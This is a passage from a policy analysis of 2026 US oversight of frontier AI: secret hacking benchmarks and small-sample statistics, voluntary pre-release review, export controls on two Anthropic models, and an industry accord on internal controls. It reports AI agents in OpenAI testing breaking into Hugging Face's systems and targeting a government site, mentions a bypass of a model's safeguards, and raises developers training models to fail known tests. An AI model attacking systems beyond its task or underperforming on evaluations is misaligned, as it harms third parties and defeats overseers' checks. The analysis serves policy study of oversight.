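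Test tasks can also leak. If the solutions end up in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling them, and a developer that knew the tasks could train its model to fail them. Classifying the benchmark reduces both problems but does not remove them, because when a model runs on its developer's servers, every task officials give it passes through those servers. The government could avoid this by running its own copy of the model, but that would create a second set of weights that could be stolen.

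Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI reports that no model could complete its expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, and that Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of them a year later. On the six longest of the shorter tasks, Mythos Preview succeeded every time, even with the low token limit. When the leading models all score close to 100 per cent, the test no longer distinguishes between them. It can still show that a model is above a lower threshold, but soon nearly every new model will be, so officials will need harder tasks to identify the most dangerous ones.

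A high score can also overstate the danger. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. AISI plans to add monitoring and live defenders.

### What ten runs can establish

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

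The NSA's threshold is secret, and outsiders do not know whether it uses a percentage at all. If the agency designated any model able to finish this attack more than half the time, the first version of Mythos Preview would fall below that threshold on raw scores and the later version would cross it, but ten runs are too few to support either conclusion.

A model does not take the same path on every run, so its score in ten runs can differ a good deal from the share it would finish in thousands. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of long-run success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

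(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of runs that succeeded, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For three successes in ten, the formula gives 0.356 ± 0.248, or 11 to 60 per cent. For six in ten, it gives 0.572 ± 0.260, or 31 to 83 per cent. The last two rows of the table show the same scores for a hypothetical 100 runs.

| Result | Score | 95 per cent interval | Settles a 50 per cent line? |
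|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (first Mythos Preview version; GPT-5.5) | 30% | 11% to 60% | No |
| 6 of 10 (later Mythos Preview version) | 60% | 31% to 83% | No |
| 30 of 100 (imagined) | 30% | 22% to 40% | Yes, below |
| 60 of 100 (imagined) | 60% | 50.2% to 69% | Yes, just above |

A model that finished exactly half its attacks in the long run would finish three or fewer out of ten about 17 per cent of the time, and six or more about 38 per cent of the time. With ten runs, the whole interval would fall on one side of the threshold only if the score were 0, 1, 9 or 10.

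The same two scores are weak evidence that the later version was better. If both versions were equally capable and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, chance would produce a gap of at least three runs about 37 per cent of the time. AISI has other evidence of improvement, because the later version finished 3 of 10 runs on Cooling Tower, a second simulated network with industrial equipment, which the first version had never completed.

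More runs would help, but at a score of 60 per cent, it takes nearly 100 to bring the bottom of the interval above 50 per cent. At up to 100 million tokens per run, that is up to 10 billion tokens. A government agency could probably afford this, and 30 days could be long enough because it can carry out many runs at once. But even 1,000 runs on one simulated network would not show how the model performs on a different one.

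Officials also need a rule for doubtful results. Designating a model whenever the top of its interval is above 50 per cent would include both versions of Mythos Preview, while waiting until the bottom is above 50 would include neither. The first rule is more cautious and makes sense while designation leads only to voluntary access for 30 days. It would be much harder to justify if designation kept a product off the market.

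### Practice since June

The first well-documented case came before the agencies had finished the framework. Before releasing the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities. On 26 June it released the models only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government had vetted the partners.

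Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited release "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open access to everyone that day. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The delay therefore fell between release to partners and release to the public, a period for which section 3 sets no rules.

Critics on both the right and the left concluded that the programme was voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called it a "de facto involuntary" licensing system on the day of the limited release. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had taken note of the export controls on Anthropic two weeks earlier. Altman's post is good evidence that OpenAI did not want the delay, but it does not show that anyone threatened the company, which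 also had a Defense Department contract and other reasons to stay on good terms with the government.

The framework was nearly complete by late July, but Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported that it was still unclear how the review would work, which models it covered, and whether it was truly voluntary. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that a White House official confirmed in early August that the framework was final and that officials would discuss it with companies that Tuesday. The official gave no details of its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

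In September, Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model for review and called the process "productive". The public has no way to judge that description. CBS News notes that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose whether one took place.

The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. One of the open questions Conner listed that day was whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, AISI could lose early access to American models, and the public would lose one of its few independent sources on what those models can do.

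The administration's later steps rely more on companies checking themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the September accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order. According to CNA, the accord's signatories committed on 3 December to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group Trump announced on 4 October, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due at about the same time.

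### Secrecy, deadlines and appeals

The reasons for keeping the test tasks secret do not apply to the rest of the procedure. A foreign spy would learn little about the hacking tests from knowing how long a review lasts or where to send an appeal. Constantin reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, so the White House is withholding a document it could publish without declassifying anything.

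De Mooy, who argues for a public threshold, also wants published rules for the review. Each review would have a time limit, after which the developer could release the model. To restrict the model for longer, officials would have to name the law that lets them do so. For every review, they would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited release, and explain the choice in writing. The government would publish yearly figures on how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

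Allowing release by default at the deadline is the most useful of these proposals, and also the riskiest. It would have forced the government to justify its limits on GPT-5.6 or drop them. But it could put a dangerous model on the market because the testers were short of staff. De Mooy's plan partly addresses this risk by letting officials extend a restriction where the law allows it.

The government's ability to limit access may affect competition as much as security. In August, De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with approved access and no published rules for joining them. A bank on the list can repair its software before a rival sees the model. Ropes & Gray warns of a "tiered system" in which some companies regularly get the best models first. The Center for American Progress says an administration could name one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave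 out the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but such favoritism would be hard to detect without published criteria.

There is also a serious case for keeping the programme informal. Agencies built it in two months, while a statute might have taken years. A statute might also have fixed in law a measure that soon went out of date, as the compute thresholds did. Ropes & Gray notes that the classified criteria will not go through the usual public comment, which makes them less accountable but much quicker to change. Developers may also share more with officials who cannot punish them for the findings.

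That last advantage depends on developers believing they can refuse. Mondaq expects participation to be nearly obligatory in practice, because a company that stays out risks damage to its reputation and closer scrutiny from national security officials. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's case-by-case interventions in June as a "shadow AI policy" without clear rules.

If the voluntary programme is obligatory in practice, it may leave developers worse off than a licensing law would. An agency that refused a licence would normally have to give reasons, which the applicant could challenge in court. A company that agrees to an official's request, even reluctantly, has no formal decision to challenge. De Mooy would give developers a written explanation and an appeal to a different authority. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants Congress to give the president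 a temporary power to restrict a model, which he does not clearly have now. Developers could contest a restriction in court, and the power would also be subject to disclosure and possibly a congressional override.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change that would not require publishing the tests. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the evaluation standards, and government agencies would keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and because they do not depend on AI developers for money, they have no stake in whether a model crosses the threshold. NIST would separately publish criteria for trusted partners. Outside assessors could catch a test with too few runs or too small a token budget, but their work would take up part of an already short review. A developer that accepts its model's score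 but objects to a delay would still need a right of appeal.

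## Export controls on named models

The voluntary review in Trump's June order gives officials no power to stop a release. Export law does let them decide who may receive a sensitive technology, and the Commerce Department has applied it to AI models in two ways. In January 2025 it issued a general rule on the weights of very large closed models, then abandoned the rule before anyone had to comply. In June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter about two named models, and both went offline worldwide that night.

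### What counts as an export

The department's Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Emailing a controlled chip's design abroad is therefore an export, just as shipping the chip is.

An export can also take place inside the United States. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the country is a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, a company that gives a controlled design to a Canadian engineer in its San Francisco office is legally exporting the design to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons.

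A licence requirement makes an export illegal until the department permits it. The exporter's application must identify the item, the recipient and the intended use, and officials can approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. This process works well enough for a manufacturer shipping machines to one factory, but it is hard to use for a public chatbot, which may gain thousands of foreign users in an hour.

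The reach of an export control on an AI model depends on what the government treats as the exported item. The clearest candidate is the model's weights, but when someone uses a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's servers and only the user's request and the model's answer cross the border. Foreign customers can therefore keep using a hosted model under a control on its weights, but not under a control on access.

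### The diffusion rule of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued the AI diffusion rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, in the last days of Biden's presidency. The rule mainly covered worldwide sales of advanced chips, but according to its summary, it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". The threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, as in Biden's 2023 order.

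The rule exempted models with open weights, even though their developers had given up all control over who used them. A licence can do little to restrict a file that anyone can already download, and export law generally does not cover published material.

Mayer Brown notes that the rule controlled model weights, not the models themselves. A developer would have needed to consider a licence before installing a copy in a foreign data centre, but not before answering a foreign customer's question from its American servers. Cloud companies also risked aiding a violation if a customer exported a controlled model's weights, so Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) advised them to ask customers about their plans.

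The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), compliance was not required until 15 May. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said would have stifled American innovation.

The AI Diffusion Rule's formal status is less clear than the announcement suggests. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced "a rescission" in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* reports that BIS still had to formalise the decision in the Federal Register, and that it told its officers not to enforce the rule in the meantime. BIS also promised a replacement.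 More than a year later, Harvard Law Review called the rule rescinded, while Mayer Brown described only a policy of non-enforcement. Mayer Brown's description is safer because a press release does not remove a published regulation. The result was the same for developers, since nobody ever needed a licence under the rule.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong limits on cybersecurity work, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer limits, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing.

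Three days later, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department uses these letters to tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence, and they take effect at once, without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used them fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China, and that they often come before a broader public rule.

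This control was far broader. Anthropic had to obtain an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any country or releasing it to any foreign person, according to the text quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries. Officials feared that such users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report carried in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to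 foreign military intelligence* (2026). Lutnick named the risk but gave no evidence for it. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that he had given no specific details of the concern.

The reported cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the problem with the White House.

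The controls allowed Americans in the United States to keep using both models, but Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). An internet address can suggest a user's country but not their citizenship, and many requests do not come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that customers had built the models into internal tools and automated agents. A request from an American company's account might have started with a foreign contractor.

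### The return of the two models

Access to Mythos 5 resumed first. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic said the approved organisations were American and that they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

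The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, although it was the version with the stronger safeguards. This was probably because officials could examine a short list of Mythos 5 users, while Fable 5 was open to anyone, so its safety depended on safeguards the government no longer trusted.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them. In his letter, he recorded Anthropic's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and inform the government of malicious activity. Spencer Fane reports that the department reserved the right to consider a new licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The letter does not define a breach or provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal before the department reimposes controls.

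Fable 5 was available again on 1 July with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous material. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also stops more harmless coding requests. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, staff to work with its evaluators, and computing power for its tests.

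| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | Closed models above 10²⁶ training operations | Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, by name |
| Controlled item | Weights | The models, including remote access to them |
| Could a developer predict it? | Yes, by counting training operations | No |
| Time to comply | About four months | About 90 minutes |
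| Public comment | Invited after BIS issued the rule | None |
| How it ended | Rescission announced before compliance was due | Withdrawn after 18 days, with a right to reimpose |

### Whether export law reaches remote access

Lawyers mostly agree that the government can treat model weights as a controlled technology, but they disagree about whether it can treat a conversation with a model the same way. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, calls the legal framework "facially plausible" but says it is far from clear that using a model remotely is an export.

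The department's own past positions are the main obstacle. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export unless it involves a transfer of technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June. In a 2016 rule, BIS also wrote that theoretical or potential access to a technology is not a release of it.

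Congress has considered filling this gap. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign users who access controlled American technology over the internet. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote his letter. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked the power. That is reasonable evidence but not proof, because Congress sometimes legislates to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have.

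Commerce could argue that access to a model transfers some of the technology, because a foreign company could use the model's answers to train its own, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often warned about. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version inside the United States as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the chance of distillation may not be enough to make access to a model a deemed export.

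Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, based on the model's answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and controlled items include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer explaining how to build such a tool might itself be controlled technology, and the user plainly receives it. But this argument would justify blocking particular answers more easily than blocking all use. Lutnick's letter named whole models and identified no controlled item they would help someone build.

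The military-intelligence provision has a similar problem of breadth. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking ability gives some factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services. But the regulation applies to listed countries such as China and Russia, while the letter also covered a British hospital and a Canadian programmer in Seattle.

The process is also open to challenge. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick asking whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in section 4817 before identifying the models as an emerging technology (letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo). Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but need not approve an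 "is informed" letter. He may be right about letters issued under the regulations alone, but that does not settle what section 4817 requires when the department also relies on that section.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the directive set aside. It argued that the department had exceeded its powers and that the model and its answers might count as "informational materials", which Congress has protected from controls under a separate emergency-powers law. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which gave the government a strong argument that the court had nothing left to decide.

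On these arguments, the department's authority looks strongest over the weights, including access to them by Anthropic's foreign engineers, and weakest over ordinary users, but ordinary users' access was what the government most wanted to stop. Controlling only the weights would have left every foreign customer with access while shutting out some of the staff best able to repair the safeguards.

### The security case

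The government's best argument starts with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same underlying model, so only its safeguards kept that ability from the public. If a credible partner shows that the safeguards can fail, officials have a reason to act before they know how serious the failure is, because nobody can take back an answer once an attacker has it.

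According to Rozenshtein's summary, David Sacks, formerly the White House's adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the problem, and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the model or withdraw it. In this account, the export control was a last resort.

Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was. It tested eight other models, some considerably weaker, and reported that all could reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but outsiders could repeat the test. It also reports that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's technical staff were more confident in the original product than the department's letter suggested.

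The shutdown also created security problems. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. British MP Tom Tugendhat complained that dozens of hospitals and companies doing vital research had lost access overnight, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). How much the shutdown protected the public depends on how far ahead Fable 5 was of the models that stayed online, and the government has not published its evidence on this.

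### No published threshold and no hearing

The letter worked as an emergency tool. It bound Anthropic within hours, which neither a new regulation nor the voluntary review could have done, and gave the company a strong reason to improve its safeguards quickly.

Lutnick had not specified a score, a level of harm or how badly a safeguard must fail, so no other developer could tell where the threshold was. The four House members asked whether the department had tested all models against one standard, and whether models without restrictions had the same ability. Anthropic argued that if every narrow bypass justified a recall, new releases would "essentially halt" across the industry, since no developer can yet build safeguards that nobody can get around.

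A secret standard also makes it hard to rule out a political motive. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government put it on a national-security blacklist. After the June letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events kept proving the Pentagon was right to expel the company. His post does not show why Commerce acted. A published threshold would have let outsiders check whether Fable 5 crossed it and whether a rival's model did too.

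In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported letting officials block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes the essay). He also wanted protection against political favouritism.

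A statute could allow quick action by letting officials suspend a model first and requiring them to defend the decision before an independent body within days. Even without a new law, the department could publish more. Mayer Brown suggests placing a control in an existing holding category for items not yet on the main list, once officials have identified the technical features that concern them. Developers would then know in advance what requires a licence, although the doubt about remote access would remain.

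Kessler expected the government to write more rules on frontier releases, but told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

### What "voluntary" means after June

When Lutnick sent the letter, Executive Order 14409 was ten days old and agencies had not yet set up the 30-day review it describes. Developers can still lawfully decline that review. But in July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that developers now know what to expect if they ignore the order's process, because the bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread. A company deciding whether to refuse the review must now consider that warning.

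Cooperating with the government did not protect Anthropic either. The company tested Fable 5 with the government before release, for weeks by its own public account, and an anonymous source close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the launch. CEPA, a Washington think tank, argues that the government switched off a model it had already reviewed and cleared. A developer that takes part in a review therefore cannot be sure that a favorable result will last.

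Taking part in the voluntary framework is still the sensible choice for most developers, because Kessler aimed his warning at those who stay out. Spencer Fane concludes that the threat of criminal penalties makes the framework "coercive in practice". This is clearest for Anthropic, which risks another licence requirement if it breaks its promise to work with the government on future releases. On the day Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to anyone, but it was still coordinating with the government over which other partners could have it.

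## Controls on models during training and internal testing

The review in Trump's June order takes place shortly before a developer shares a model with partners, and Lutnick's export controls applied to two models that were already on the market. Neither helps if a model does damage while its developer is still training or testing it. That happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that can act on computers with little supervision. The agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

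In early August, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned further hacks by agents. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own agents. *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also targeted an Australian government website.

According to OpenAI's August technical report and Fortune's coverage, the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. A duty to report such incidents immediately would have achieved nothing before then, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report.

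### When each trigger would have applied

Suppose a developer decides in December to train a very large model, starts in March, and tests it as an agent in July. It gives the model to a group of banks on 1 October and to the public in November. The table shows when each federal trigger would apply and what difference that trigger could make if the model broke into another company's systems during the July tests.

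| Trigger | When it applies | Possible effect on the July tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planned training (Biden's 2023 order, on the draft quarterly schedule) | 15 January | Officials know about the training run and its security, but cannot stop a test |
| Threshold score (June 2026 order) | Whenever the developer asks for an assessment | None, unless the developer asks before July |
| Sharing with partners (June 2026 order) | 1 September at the earliest | None |
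| Training itself (September 2026 accord) | March | The company's own controls should prevent or detect the break-in |

A threshold score would be an awkward trigger even if the developer asked early. A hacking test measures how well a model attacks when told to, but in July the agents attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. A skilled model that stays inside its test environment is less dangerous to outsiders than a weaker one that leaves it. Officials would also need to test how a model behaves when an attack would help it finish a task but nobody has asked for one.

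California's SB 53 goes a little further than the federal instruments. It requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. But developers must report an incident only if it involves death, injury or a link to catastrophic risk, so a break-in that affected only a company's computers might not have to be reported.

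### The text of the accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence covers training and internal testing, which the June order does not cover. Trump posted the one-page document on Truth Social on 29 September, and The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. The companies agree to four "layers of controls and audits".

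The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment. Alignment here means whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The text lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples ("areas like"), so companies may add others. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, which Biden's 2023 definition included, and does not mention models deceiving their overseers, though "alignment" could cover that.

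The same layer includes a promise to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This wording closely fits the July incident. Companies can still run hacking tests, because an agent that attacks the target its testers chose is doing what they intended, but the promise rules out an agent moving on to a real company's servers.

The other three layers are the internal checking team, the external auditor or evaluator, and the board committee. The checking team must make sure someone fixes any problems it finds. The committee receives reports from the teams and the auditors and must make sure the company acts on them.

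The auditor checks only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. A developer with weak controls that work as designed could therefore pass. Business Standard's *US AI accord* also points out that the text names no common auditor and no single testing method. One company could hire accountants to check that staff followed the procedures, while another could hire hackers to test whether an agent could escape. Both companies would have kept their promise, but the second check would be much more useful.

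None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to the government. The text also does not give the auditor or the internal team the power to halt a training run. The board already had that power.

### Who signed, and what their signatures are worth

Chief executives signed for five of the six companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for the sixth. According to Hindustan Times, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, AMD's Lisa Su and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting but did not sign.

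The accord describes controls for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models". Crowell & Moring notes that few companies train such models but far more deploy them, and that it is unclear whether deployers will adopt the accord. The six signatories cannot make commitments for other companies, including frontier developers that did not sign and start-ups founded later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it has no legal force. The Federal Trade Commission can sometimes act against a company that deceives consumers by breaking a public promise, so it could enforce the accord indirectly. But the commission would have to show that a company's controls were not "robust", the accord's term, and that would be hard without an agreed standard.

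The accord also repeats much of what companies had already promised. Biden obtained commitments from leading AI companies in July and September 2023, including internal and external red-team testing for biological and cyber risks. According to the text of the September round, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended to keep the commitments in effect until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. No such federal regulations followed. The Associated Press report in WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* notes that companies were already taking some of the 2026 measures or had promised to take them. The accord's clearest advance on the 2023 text is its attention to a company's whole system of controls, with a named team and a board committee responsible for it.

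### The December timetable

At a meeting with the signatories on 3 December, administration officials set the deadline for hiring external auditors a month before the deadline for minimum standards on internal controls. During that month, auditors may have only a company's own rules to judge it against.

CNA also reports that by the end of December each company will announce a process for setting up its controls. The wording on the board committees is weaker than the rest because the companies only "will aim to" have them meet by the target date.

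The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). This could produce a common standard faster than six companies working separately, but the companies being audited would then write the standard. Coordination also carries a legal risk. Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. An agreement on how to isolate a test environment should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement to delay products until everyone's controls are ready would be harder to defend, because rivals who jointly hold back supply can harm their customers.

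At the same meeting, the officials and companies discussed recent discoveries by American AI companies that affect the security of encryption. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries do not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Release-based review could also miss discoveries like these, since a company could make them with a model it never releases.

### The Super Intelligence Force

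At the September meeting, Trump suggested that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he put the new Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office.

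The force's 120-day report, due around 1 February 2027, will also cover the federal government's role. Trump's post, quoted in Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* (2026), lists keeping America in the lead and protecting the interests of all Americans among the force's purposes. Clayton emphasised keeping the lead when he told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high."

Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* also summarises the Journal's description of the force's charter. The force will review AI risks and how the government now receives reports of hacks, breaches and other incidents. It will then recommend how to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Officials told the Journal that the force would leave risk management primarily to industry. The force can continue beyond 120 days if necessary, or hand its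 functions to an agency.

The review of incident reporting could be the most useful part of this work, because in July the victim disclosed the attack before the developer knew its agents were involved. The limit to "existing authorities" matters more for prevention than for reporting. The force can recommend better use of laws such as the Defense Production Act, but a general duty to isolate models during testing would probably need a new statute.

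The December meeting on the accord is the task force's main publicly reported action so far. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom the Journal lists as a member, had already told Axios that "it is the people at the labs who have to accept responsibility" (quoted in The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*).

### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

The accord requires signatories to monitor their models' capabilities but sets no capability level at which they must act. Each company sets its own threshold, usually in a published safety policy. OpenAI's policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, shows how such a threshold can work and what its weaknesses are.

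The April 2025 version of the framework has two levels for dangerous capabilities, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is rated Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working exploits for them without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

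OpenAI must have adequate safeguards for a High model before releasing it. For a Critical model, it must also have safeguards during development. The Critical level therefore triggers controls in the period before release, which the June order barely addresses.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and described this as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached Critical, and had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical cyber level in *Path to Astra* (2026).

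OpenAI then limited Astra's release. It began giving the model to selected organisations on 3 September and planned to widen access later. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced requests for hacking help.

OpenAI restricted internal work 25 days before it made the designation, while it was still unsure whether the designation was warranted. A rule that required proof would have let that work continue. No statute required the pause, which put OpenAI at a disadvantage in the competition to release its next model. However, the restrictions came several weeks after the Hugging Face incident, so they are weaker evidence of what the framework would have achieved without that incident.

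The weakness is that OpenAI wrote the definition, decided whether Astra met it, and judged which safeguards were good enough. The 2025 framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Axios reported in August that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident. The new rules may well be stricter, but OpenAI doesn't need outside approval for them.

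Another developer could set its highest capability level well above OpenAI's, or have no level that applies during training, and still satisfy the accord. An auditor could then report that both companies' controls were operating as intended, even if one company would strictly isolate a model that the other would not isolate at all. Common minimum standards could fix this if they include capability levels. The summaries of the December agreement mention areas of risk but no levels.

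### The government as a customer

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. The systems they adopt must be controllable, so a developer that wants these agencies as customers has a commercial reason to consider control during training.

A developer can still sell a well-behaved finished model to the Defense Department even if an earlier version caused trouble in testing. The passages that the Congressional Research Service quotes also do not specify how an agency should measure whether a system is controllable.

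The memorandum's provision on data centres applies earlier in a model's life. The defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the NSA's director are to work with companies, through the AI Security Center, on the security of data centres and advanced AI technology. This work may include sharing information, joint testing and research, and technical support. Its most obvious use is to protect model weights from foreign spies, who can steal them long before a release. It could also help contain a model, since close monitoring of a data centre's outgoing traffic makes it easier to detect an agent contacting a third party's computers. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the provision offers companies help but does not set a security standard they must meet.

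### Self-policing and mandatory audits

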